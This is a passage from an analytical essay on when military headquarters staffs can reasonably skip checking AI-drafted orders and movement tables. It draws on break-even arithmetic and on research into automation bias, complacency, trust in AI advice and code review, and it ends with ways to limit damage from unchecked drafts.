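| Larger maze, no route shown | 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 | Rose |
| Added a drawn route | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
| Added a drawn route | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Added a drawn route | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Wrote the route out instead of drawing it | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Rose |
| Turned the drawn route blue once it crossed a wall | 50 × 50 | Fell to zero |
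| Raised the bonus per right answer from 1 cent to 50 | 50 × 50 | Fell |

The researchers expected the drawn route to help on the medium mazes, and the estimate leaned that way, but its 95 percent interval included zero. They suggest that these mazes were too easy for the route to save much effort. The written directions were no better than having no route. The zero for the blue route comes from only 15 people, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

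In the bonus study's statistical models, the drawn route reduced overreliance by more than twice as much as the fifty-fold increase in pay. If the same holds in a headquarters, a movement table that shows its vehicle counts and speeds would reduce overreliance more than a reminder that the table is important.

The last study measured how much pay participants would give up to see a route through a maze. They chose between solving the maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the route as well for fewer credits, and the researchers adjusted the lower payment until participants had no preference. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

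These studies show that overreliance changes in the direction it would for a sensible person, but not that its level was sensible. Someone who checks far too little may still check a bit more when the pay goes up. The sensible level in the bonus study can be roughly estimated from what participants earned, which was $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. Accepting every suggestion gives the right answer four times in five. With a 50-cent bonus, making sure of the right answer is therefore worth another 10 cents, or 30 seconds at that wage. With a 1-cent bonus, it is worth a fifth of a cent, or just over half a second, and nobody can check a 50 × 50 maze that fast. Considering money alone, the best strategy in the 1-cent rounds was to accept every suggestion, which counts as 100 percent overreliance on the study's measure. Participants had other reasons to try, though, and a few said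 they enjoyed the mazes.

### Why higher stakes may not help

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants made a judgement, saw an AI's verdict, and then confirmed or changed their answer. Some expected a fixed payment. Others could lose part of a bonus with each mistake, 80 cents of $2 on reviews marked high-stakes and 10 cents of $1 on those marked low-stakes.

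Haduong and Smith concluded that high stakes improve the use of advice. When the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, participants switched to the AI's answer more often under high stakes than under fixed pay. When the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, participants under high stakes kept their answer about as often as those on fixed pay. On low-stakes reviews, they kept it less often than those on fixed pay, so labelling an item unimportant may have made people more careless than not labelling it at all.

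These are weak results. The differences were statistically significant but very small, and final accuracy was 48 or 49 percent under every form of payment, no better than a coin toss. The researchers also discarded about three-quarters of the submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks. When they repeated the experiment with an explanation beside each verdict, the advantage of high stakes was no longer significant.

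Extra effort probably helps more with the mazes than with the reviews. Anyone who works long enough at a maze can find the exit, but an ordinary reader who spends another minute on a hotel review still can't tell who wrote it. Under the break-even rule, a larger loss makes a check more valuable only in proportion to the chance that the check finds the error. If a commander tells his staff that the paragraph on the enemy's next move is vital, an officer may read it three times and still miss an error.

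The explanations in the two experiments differ in the same way. A route through a wall is visibly wrong. Haduong and Smith's tool highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict, and in one example it marked the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review, which a reader cannot check against anything. With these highlights, participants who could lose a bonus resisted wrong verdicts less often than those on fixed pay, and the difference was significant on the low-stakes reviews.

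### Looking without seeing

Weighing effort against reward does not easily explain why someone would make the check and still miss a plain contradiction. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, designed two experiments that could detect such misses. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the student could accept or investigate. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the computer logged every reading each student opened.

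The researchers had also worked out which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, and others needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two control actions, because two different faults produced the same readings. The students had several hours of training, and the researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it.

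In the first experiment, 42 students had the aid and 14 did not. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got the next one wrong. Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid identified that fault correctly, but 18 of the 42 with it accepted the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed, but they spent no longer on each one than they had on ordinary faults. The students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

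The second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether they had taken in the readings they opened. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had looked at and what those readings had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
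| – had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| – had opened them all | 11 | 5 |
| – of these, could not report what they showed | not tested | 4 |
| – of these, knew they contradicted the aid | not tested | 1 |

Three of the four students who could not report the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. The student who knew about the contradiction could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

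Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people end up following a wrong aid, and each can happen in a headquarters. For example, an AI-drafted movement table might assume that a battalion has 60 vehicles when the battalion's report gives 80. An officer whose check is incomplete releases the table without opening the report. An officer who discounts contrary information reads the figure of 80 but keeps the table. An officer who looks without seeing opens the report but doesn't take in the figure, and would say if asked that it was 60.

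The last is the worst for a staff, because the check takes as long as a real one and everybody then treats the table as checked. In the earlier example, the 20-minute check used one battalion-hour and was worth 1.71 when it caught nine errors in ten. If the officer checks without paying attention and catches three in ten, it is worth 0.57, which is less than the hour it uses. Skipping it would be better, and the staff would know that nobody had checked the table.

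Eleven errors are too few to show how common each form is, and a click does not prove that anyone looked at the reading. Looking at a reading without taking it in could also be a way of saving effort. Clicking is easier than interpreting, so a student who has been told to check might keep clicking without thinking about the readings. Manzey and colleagues suggest something close to this, that the students kept up the checks they had learned in training but no longer gave them attention. Unlike people who knowingly take a shortcut, these students did not seem to realize they had taken one.

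The same experiments also contain evidence that students weighed effort against benefit. Students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but completed only 91.1 percent of the necessary steps for the hardest. As they gained experience, they dropped readings that were useful but not essential and kept checking the essential ones, which Manzey and colleagues describe as an efficient use of effort. Students also responded to evidence about the aid. Of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start of the session, two accepted its later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

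### When a missed failure is complacency

Researchers often call people complacent when they monitor an automated system too little and miss its failures. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported in 1993 that people miss more failures when an automated system's reliability stays constant than when it varies, and described this as automation-induced complacency. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures could not prove it. Their argument has four premises:

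1. An operator with several things to monitor cannot watch them all continuously, so he looks at each from time to time.
2. For each one there is a best rate of looking, which depends on how fast it can go wrong, how much a missed failure matters, and what else needs his attention.
3. An operator who looks at exactly the best rate will still miss some failures, because they happen between looks.
4. Complacency means looking less often than the best rate.

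An operator who misses a failure may not have been complacent. Suppose a fault shows on a display for two minutes and, given his other work, the best the operator can do is check the display every five minutes. He will miss three faults in five despite doing nothing wrong. To show that he was complacent, a researcher has to work out the best checking rate, measure his actual rate, and find that it was lower.

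The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because people also use "complacent" for someone who looks often enough but pays no attention. The students who opened all the readings but could not report them were not complacent by Moray and Inagaki's definition, yet they missed what they were checking for. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often people look and what they take in.

Moray and Inagaki were also concerned about blame. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." It also describes how Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified track-worker accidents and incidents going back to 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 percent of them. Aerossurance points out that the label may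 have been convenient. Investigators also see only the days when something went wrong. If crews took the same shortcuts on thousands of uneventful days, the 75 percent figure does not show whether the shortcuts were unreasonable.

The article favours a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the word and ask instead whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. That is the right question to ask an officer who released a bad table, though he may answer it differently once he knows how the operation turned out.

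*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* puts Moray and Inagaki's proposal into practice. It models people in a flight simulation who handle several tasks while one runs automatically, and scores how efficiently they divide their attention. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which on its own looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If reliable automation were making them complacent, their monitoring should have become worse as its flawless record grew, so the poor overall result needs another explanation.

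In this model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on how reliable the automation is. That seems to conflict with the break-even rule, in which a lower error rate makes a check less valuable. The difference may be that a flight operator has to catch a failure soon after it begins, so how often he must look depends on how quickly trouble develops. An officer with a finished movement table checks it once or not at all, so the error rate directly affects whether the check is worthwhile.

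Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), treats complacency in monitoring and automation bias in decisions as overlapping results of a shift in attention. The shift occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. This counts against the view that people are only making a choice, because a choice ought to change when someone learns it is a bad one. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which trained pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

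But a busy staff ought to move attention from a reliable tool to the work that needs it. The review explains where the attention goes and why people then accept wrong advice, but not whether they moved too much of it. Judging that requires the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for.

### What a count of accepted errors leaves out

Experiments on AI advice usually measure overreliance as Vasconcelos and colleagues did, using only the cases where the AI was wrong. But people had to decide whether to check the AI's output without knowing whether it was wrong. The measure therefore counts accepting a wrong output as overreliance even when not checking was a reasonable choice.

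In this invented example, two planners each receive 100 AI drafts and know how often their own drafts are wrong. A check takes 10 minutes and finds any error. Fixing an error takes no time, but releasing one loses the units 60 minutes, so checking is worthwhile when more than one draft in six is wrong. The first planner's drafts are wrong 5 percent of the time, and he checks none of them. The second planner's drafts are wrong 30 percent of the time, and he checks every other one.

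| | First planner | Second planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 5 | 30 |
| Drafts checked | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts released | 5 | 15 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 50% |
| Minutes lost to checks and errors | 300 | 1,400 |
| Minutes lost under the best policy | 300 (check none) | 1,000 (check all) |
| Avoidable loss in minutes | 0 | 400 |

By the usual measure, the first planner is twice as overreliant as the second, even though he made the best choice available and the second wasted 400 minutes. If the first planner checked everything, his overreliance would fall to zero, but the time lost would more than triple.

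The measure can also miss a bad habit. If a fifth of a tool's drafts are wrong, a planner who releases three without checking has about an even chance that all three are right. If they are, he has no accepted errors on his record, even though each draft was worth checking.

To separate a good bet from a bad one, an experiment has to record three things that a count of accepted errors leaves out:

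- **The error rate that participants had grounds to expect.** Vasconcelos and colleagues did not state the AI's accuracy, though people could get some idea of it from practice rounds with feedback.
- **The cost of the check.** Timing a full check also shows how many errors a careful checker finds.
- **The value of the time.** Participants need something else worth doing with the minutes they save. In the life-support experiments, students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon, but no one put a price on those tasks, so it is impossible to say whether a skipped reading was worth skipping.

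Together with the loss from each accepted error, these give a break-even rate for every condition, and the researchers can score people by their avoidable loss. They can then raise the pay for the other task. People who are choosing sensibly will correctly respond by checking less, and their overreliance will go up. People whose checking is habitual will not change. To identify people who look at the readings without taking them in, the researchers would still have to stop some participants, as Manzey and colleagues did, and ask what the readings were.

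Researchers must also decide from whose point of view to value a check. The credits method in the maze experiments measures how much the person making a check values it. But most of the loss from a bad table falls on the battalions, so an experiment should score officers on the battalions' hours.

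## How does a defensible omission become systematic overreliance?

An officer who releases an AI-drafted movement table unchecked may be making a sound decision. In the version of the earlier example with the larger loss, an error loses 20 battalion-hours and a check uses one, so checking is worthwhile only if more than about 6 percent of tables are wrong. If 2 percent are wrong, an unchecked table loses 0.4 battalion-hours on average and a checked one about 1.06, including the check. At that error rate, skipping the check is the better decision each time, even if he does it every day for a month.

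Then the brigade moves to new ground, or the vendor updates the model, and 12 percent of the tables are wrong. An unchecked table now loses 2.4 battalion-hours and a checked one 1.35. If he carries on as before, his defensible omission becomes systematic overreliance, a habit of skipping checks that are worth the time they take.

### Staffs that don't check don't see errors

A staff that stops checking its drafts will learn how often they are wrong only if units find and report the errors, which is a slow way to learn. If units notice half of the bad tables and report half of those, a staff with a 12 percent error rate will hear of one bad table for every 33 it sends out.

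Overconfidence in the tool is also more likely to last than underconfidence, because a staff that overrates its tool stops checking, while one that underrates it keeps checking and finds out. If 100 staffs use a tool that gets 10 percent of tables wrong, and each stops checking when its first three tables are right, about 73 will stop even though the tool's error rate is above break-even. After that, they collect no evidence that could change their minds.

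Experiments support this mechanism better than any of the others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the chatbot was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

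When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they adopted a consistently right chatbot's answer 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one's 21 percent. Without that feedback, participants adopted the right chatbot's answer 38 percent of the time and the wrong one's 48 percent. Trust tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

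The participants, many of them psychology students, were not allowed to look anything up, whereas a staff could open the status report but chooses not to. In both cases, nobody learns whether the answer was right. The chatbot also tried to persuade people, which a drafting tool normally doesn't do, so the percentages probably don't carry over to a headquarters.

Feedback does not fully prevent overreliance either. In the experiment where 123 students received it, they still adopted the chatbot's wrong answer to the fifth question 61 percent of the time, after watching it fail four times. They were unsure of their own answers to that question, and the researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) suggests that early feedback may settle people's opinion of an AI, so that later corrections hardly change it. It proposes, among other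 things, showing users a running summary of the tool's record instead of single corrections.

Some people skip checks before they have any record of a tool's reliability. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 participants reported, after only a short session with an AI literature-review tool, that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. That omission would not be defensible even at the start, because they had no basis for estimating the tool's error rate.

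Better tools may make the problem harder to notice. *WordEval* (2026), a test of how well AI systems edit Word documents, sorts failures into missing files, invalid files, and valid files with the wrong result. Anthropic's Opus 5 produced no invalid files, and 59 of its 83 failures were valid files with the wrong result. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no file in 41.7 percent of cases. A staff will notice a missing file without checking the work, but it has to check a valid file to find the errors in it. Most of Opus 5's mistakes concerned document properties and structure, so the test is weak evidence about wrong times or grid references.

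Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* takes this further with a thought experiment. If a robotic car makes the correct decision 99 percent of the time, its driver has to grab the wheel every day and stays alert. At 99.99 percent he has to intervene about one day in 100, so he relaxes, his skills fade, and eventually the car crashes. The article offers no data, but a staff can face the same problem. For example, a staff whose checkers catch nine errors in ten might check every table when 10 percent are wrong, so that 1 percent of the tables it releases contain an error. If an update cuts the error rate to 2 percent and the staff stops checking, the battalions receive twice as many bad tables, even though the tool makes one-fifth as many errors. The decision to stop checking is still right, because the time saved is worth more than the extra errors, but a commander who hears only that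 the tool has improved may expect fewer bad tables.

Model updates also make old evidence obsolete, and American policy is to adopt them quickly. In an AI strategy memorandum signed on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US Department of War's AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). One developer released notable new models in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, a staff would have to check four or five tables a week to collect the 50 or so clean ones it needs before the next model arrives.

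### Small risks add up

At an error rate of 2 percent per item, 100 unchecked items contain two errors on average, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. At 10 percent, they contain ten errors on average, and the chance of at least one is almost 100 percent. The expected number of errors is the better guide to the damage because it grows fivefold, while the chance of at least one error rises only slightly.

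This arithmetic doesn't turn a good bet into a bad one, because the hours spent on checking add up in the same way.

Accumulated errors do more harm when they make each other worse. If one battalion is late, its neighbour can cover for it, but two late battalions may wreck the attack. Suppose an order has ten unchecked items, and a single error loses 20 battalion-hours while two or more lose 200. The expected loss is 6.6 battalion-hours if each item has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and 60 if each has a 10 percent chance, so a fivefold rise in the error rate raises the loss ninefold. Checking all ten items would use 10 battalion-hours. A staff that skips the checks because its estimate of the error rate is out of date therefore loses far more than it would if the losses simply added up.

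Errors can also build up inside one document. A staff that asks a model to update its logistics estimate twice a day will have made 20 successive edits after ten days. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and crystallography. They had each model make an edit and then reverse it, ten times over, with no human correction. A perfect model would have returned the original document. By the end, the three best models had damaged an average of 25 percent of the content.

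Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, then 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. A staff that checked only the first update would have thought the two models about equally good. The researchers describe the errors as sparse but severe, the kind that a reader skimming the latest version could easily miss.

The damage slowed as edits accumulated. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 percent after two edits and 80.9 percent after twenty. If it had kept losing the same proportion every two edits, it would have ended at 72 percent. In staff work, unlike in the test, new status reports also overwrite old figures and remove some old errors, but errors remain in assumptions that nobody updates, such as the fuel consumption rate.

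### One error in every plan

Items in an order are rarely independent. If each of 100 items independently had a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the order would contain two errors on average and have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. If the items instead draw on ten sources, ten items each, and each source has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the average is still two errors. But the chance of any error falls to 18 percent, and an order that does contain errors has 11 on average. The staff therefore tends to see several clean orders in a row, followed by a very bad one, and the clean orders encourage it to stop checking.

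Copying has the same effect across units. If three battalions each write their own timeline, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of getting the start time wrong, all three will be wrong about eight times in a million. If they all paste in a brigade paragraph with the same chance of error, all three will be wrong 2 percent of the time. The average number of wrong battalions is the same, but when the brigade's time is wrong, no battalion is on the right schedule to help the others. The error is also harder to notice, because neighbours with different start times would telephone to ask why, while neighbours with the same wrong time have no reason to.

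Copying may affect the decision to check less than it seems to. If a division sends one movement table to three brigades, an error might lose 60 battalion-hours instead of 20. But if checking the table holds up all three brigades, the delay triples too, and the break-even rate stays close to 6 percent. It falls to about 2 percent only if the check still uses only one battalion-hour, perhaps because the brigades can do other work while they wait.

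Headquarters copied orders long before AI, and a human planner's wrong boundary always reached every battalion. Fewer people may now have to handle the information on the way down. In *Giving Time Back to the Rifle Company*, Marine lieutenants Steinbach and Bergstrom describe this from a rifle company's perspective. They built a planning tool called Scheme O, which uses a friendly position, an enemy position and the line of fire between them to calculate safety lines around supporting fire. It makes no tactical decisions. In two exercises, the company and its platoons worked from the same planning picture and no longer redid work that another level had already done.

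By the lieutenants' account, this saved several hours at both levels. But a wrong enemy position would have shifted every safety line drawn from it, in the company's plan and in every platoon's. A platoon commander plotting the same lines by hand might have noticed that the position made no sense on the ground. Steinbach and Bergstrom want leaders to learn the work by hand first because someone who cannot do it cannot tell when the output is wrong. They have a financial interest in the tool and mention no errors. Their account describes how sharing works but doesn't show that it spreads mistakes, so the harm from copied AI drafts remains a hypothesis.

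### The staff saves the time and the units bear the error

A planner who skips a check saves himself the 20 minutes. If the table is wrong, the battalions lose the 20 battalion-hours, and he loses perhaps two hours writing a fragmentary order and answering calls. Counting only his own time, he would break even at an error rate of about 19 percent, while the brigade as a whole breaks even at 6 percent. At error rates between those two, he will skip checks that the brigade needs. If the units report only half of the errors they find, his break-even rate rises to 37 percent.

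Units have good reasons not to report the errors they fix. Pitts watched four company commanders sort out a shared route, and they probably had more urgent work that night than telling the headquarters about it. But the staff doesn't see errors that subordinates fix without reporting, so the better subordinates are at coping, the more reliable the drafts look to the staff.

The same separation can also have the opposite effect, because the units bear the consequences of delay too. Steinbach and Bergstrom point out that a late order takes time from the platoon that receives it, then from the squad leader, and finally from the Marines who need to rehearse. A planner who fears having his name on a wrong table, but feels nothing when the order leaves 20 minutes late, will check too much. American staffs have long run over their third of the available time, which suggests that headquarters have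 always found it easy to use up other people's time. Whether a staff checks too much or too little probably depends on whether its commander asks about lateness or about errors.

### When deadlines shrink to match

Faster drafting would ease the pressure if deadlines stayed the same, but they may get shorter. In his memorandum to the department, Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and orders monthly reports on how quickly its main AI projects deploy their tools and complete an operational cycle. One of those projects covers AI agents for battle management and decision support, including campaign planning. He also writes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He wants to remove testing and certification rules that slow fielding, but those rules are one source of data on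 error rates.

The sentence on risk is about how fast the department adopts AI, but commanders can tell from it which of the two mistakes their superiors mind more. None of this requires a brigade to plan faster or a captain to leave a table unchecked.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in a video during the war with Iran that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Small Wars Journal's *Update from CENTCOM Commander on Operation Epic Fury* (2026) dates the video to 11 March. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that he was describing systems that sift large amounts of data so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react, and that he said humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets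 in 12 days, or about one every three minutes. Cooper did not say how the forces used the time they saved. At that pace, they almost certainly used much of the available time to hit more targets, though nobody has published how long each one took to verify.

A shorter deadline can eliminate the check without anyone intending it. A hypothetical staff has 24 hours to prepare an order and spends six of them writing it by hand. With a model, drafting takes half an hour and checking takes three hours, so the staff now needs 21.5 hours. A division that hears only about the 5.5 hours saved on drafting may set the next deadline at 18.5 hours, which leaves no time for the check. A deadline of 21.5 hours would have kept the check and still given the battalions 2.5 more hours than before.

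There is little evidence on whether deadlines move this way, and some of it suggests otherwise. The Louisiana brigade put its saved time into wargaming. Steinbach and Bergstrom report that their company spent its recovered hours studying the enemy, refining the plan and rehearsing. In both cases, somebody outside the unit had fixed the exercise timetable, so the deadline could not move up in response to faster planning, whereas an opponent who was also speeding up would force the unit to issue its order sooner.

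### A company that doubled its output

Software development offers a comparison backed by data. Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written around 90 percent of them.

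The number of people reviewing grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives rough totals:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
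| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a human | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than ever, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold. Writing code faster did not give anyone spare time to check it. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Developers also worked about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7 to 11 percent.

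Output barely moved when the officer announced his target, but a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. So an organisation can fill the hours AI saves with new work even when the order to speed up has little effect by itself.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if skipped reviews had let many more faults through. The share that the company merged stayed almost level, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results reasonably suggest that many of the skipped reviews had never found much, and that dropping them was defensible. Automated reviewers had also taken over part of the work and covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end.

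He and colleagues caution that a steady merge rate means little once reviewers become more lenient, and that neither measure picks up hidden defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality but that slower damage remains possible. A headquarters has less room for error because a brigade cannot undo a road march the way a software company can undo a change in minutes.

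Other software data suggest that a few people may cause much of the drop in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so the most prolific contributors probably cause it. In a headquarters, that would mean looking at the two or three officers who generate most of the drafts before blaming the whole staff.

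### Four questions for a commander

A commander cannot tell a defensible omission from a habit by looking at one unchecked table. He can ask about the pattern around it.

**Do checks stay skipped when time is available?** A staff has more time to spare in a quiet planning cycle, so more checks become worth making. The commander can compare what the staff checked on its busiest night with what it checked on its quietest day. If the two lists are the same, a shortage of time was not the reason for the skipped checks. That result would fit the alien puzzles, where people mostly kept their hurried habits after the timer was gone.

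The commander should ask whether anyone can state the error rate, its basis, and which model version and type of product it covers. "About one march time in forty, from the checks we've logged since the last update" is a good answer even if the figure is rough. "We haven't had any problems" is a bad answer because a staff that has stopped checking would say that whatever the true rate was.

**Do omissions vary with the risk?** Staffs should check start times and boundaries more often than radio frequencies, and an unfamiliar officer's draft more closely than an expert's, but the opposite can happen. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, finds that reviewers approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. A staff that skips the same share of checks on everything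 isn't weighing the risk of each omission.

To find out whether subordinates report back the errors they find, the commander can ask each battalion's operations officer to list the corrections he made to the last three orders, then ask his own staff to list the errors it knows about. Errors that appear only on the battalions' lists are ones the staff hasn't learned about.

A single bad answer may have an innocent explanation. For example, a staff in its first week with a new tool has no error rate to quote, and a staff whose products all matter equally has no reason to vary its checks. Bad answers to all four questions are hard to explain except as habit.

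### Two staffs that skip the same check

In this invented case, two brigades prepare for the same attack. At two in the morning, each releases an AI-drafted movement table without the 20-minute check.

| | North brigade | South brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Last quiet cycle | Checked every table | Checked none |
| Error rate | 1 in 90, from a log it shares with two other brigades | "It's been fine" |
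| Other items that night | Checked start times and boundaries | Released everything unchecked |
| Corrections by battalions | Come back in the daily report | Two at the last rehearsal, neither reported |

Suppose North and South brigades both leave their AI-drafted tables unchecked. South's table turns out to be right, but North's is wrong and two of its battalions meet at a crossroads. A commander who judges by results will reprimand the wrong brigade. With an error rate of 1 in 90, North accepted an expected loss of about 0.2 battalion-hours to save one. If South's true error rate was 12 percent, it accepted an expected loss of 2.4 battalion-hours to save one, and still had an 88 percent chance that its table would be right.

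Two weeks later, the vendor replaces the model in both headquarters. North brigade's log now covers a model the brigade no longer uses. If its officers keep relying on the figure of one in 90, they will have no better reason than South brigade to leave the next table unchecked.

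## How can a staff release an unchecked draft and limit the damage?

After the model change, North brigade could check every table until it had a new log, and South brigade ought to start a log, but both may lack the time on the next busy night. A staff that must send out an unchecked draft can still limit the harm with measures that take minutes instead of hours, though each has a weakness that shows up under pressure.

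### Checking after release

The staff can issue the order with its unchecked items marked, keep checking while the battalions plan, and send a fragmentary order if it finds a mistake.

Suppose a full check of a brigade order takes three hours. If the brigade holds the order until the check is done, three battalions each wait three hours, a certain loss of 9 battalion-hours. If it releases the order at once and finds an error two hours later, the battalions lose at most 6 battalion-hours, plus some amount C from the confusion of a correction. With an even chance of an error, early release loses at most 0.5 × (6 + C) battalion-hours on average, which is less than 9 as long as C is below 12.

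| Chance that the order contains an error | Early release is better if C is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84 |
| 25% | 30 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 75% | 6 |
| 100% | 3 |

These limits assume that the battalions can do nothing useful while they wait and that the error turns up after two hours. If a good warning order lets them use half of the three hours, holding the order loses only 4.5 battalion-hours, and at an even chance of error the limit on C falls from 12 to 3. If the error turns up at the end of the check, the rework rises to 9 battalion-hours and the limit falls from 12 to 9. If the error turns up after two hours but affects only one battalion, it wastes only 2 battalion-hours and the limit rises to 16.

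A check that wasn't worth making before release can be worth making afterward. In the earlier movement-table example with a loss of 8, a 20-minute check caused one battalion-hour of delay and saved 0.63, so the staff skipped it. After release, nobody is waiting for the check. Correcting an error now takes 1 battalion-hour for the fix, up to 1 for wasted work and perhaps 2 for confusion, so catching it saves only 4 of the 8. The check therefore saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 4, or 0.36 battalion-hours, and takes only 20 minutes of the planner's time. If he has nothing urgent to do, he should make it, even though he was right to skip it before release.

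The method fails once the battalions have acted. The staff should therefore check items in the order units will act on them, such as tonight's routes before tomorrow's resupply. A fragmentary order that tells a unit to move on receipt leaves no time to correct anything. *Combat Orders*, an appendix to an old Army field manual, says a headquarters may first issue an order as a plan, which becomes an order at a stated hour. Until then, the battalions can study the ground, brief and rehearse from the plan while the staff corrects it.

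The method can also fail if the correction does not reach every battalion. If each of three battalions has a 90 percent chance of getting the correction before it moves, all three get it only 73 percent of the time. In most of the remaining cases, two battalions follow the new timetable and one follows the old, which can be worse than all three following the old one. If such a mismatch loses 40 battalion-hours, this risk adds about 11 to C, nearly the whole limit of 12.

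Having every battalion read the change back takes a few minutes and removes most of this risk. Marine staffs already hold confirmation briefs after they issue an order, according to Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk*, a page from a planning course, and a headquarters can use those briefs to check that each unit has the current version. The headquarters should also limit the number of corrections, because the company leaders Perez writes for have little time to plan and each correction interrupts them. The staff can save up changes to radio frequencies for one message, but it should send a changed route immediately.

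A useful mark on an unchecked item names the item, the officer checking it and the time he will finish: "Vehicle count for 2nd Battalion unconfirmed, movement officer will confirm by 1600." A general warning at the top that AI drafted the order and nobody has fully checked it doesn't help a battalion decide what to do. If three battalions then spend 20 minutes each checking the movement table, they lose the battalion-hour that early release was supposed to save. The mark belongs in the sentence it qualifies, because a battalion that pastes the paragraph into its own order will probably leave out a warning at the top.

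The last weakness is that nothing forces anyone to finish the check after release. The next mission can arrive and 1600 can pass with the check still unfinished. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review of AI systems that write software, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. Checking after release is advisory unless the order contains a stopping point. The brigade can add one by telling the battalions not to leave their assembly areas until it has confirmed the table. This causes no delay if the check is finished on time, but if it isn't, three battalions have to wait.

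### Checking a few items by lot

A staff that skips every check because of the break-even rule learns nothing about its tool. It can avoid this by still checking a few items. It should choose them at random, because an officer who picks them will tend to pick items that are quick to check or look odd, and the staff will then learn little about the rest. Numbering the lines of the draft and rolling dice is good enough.

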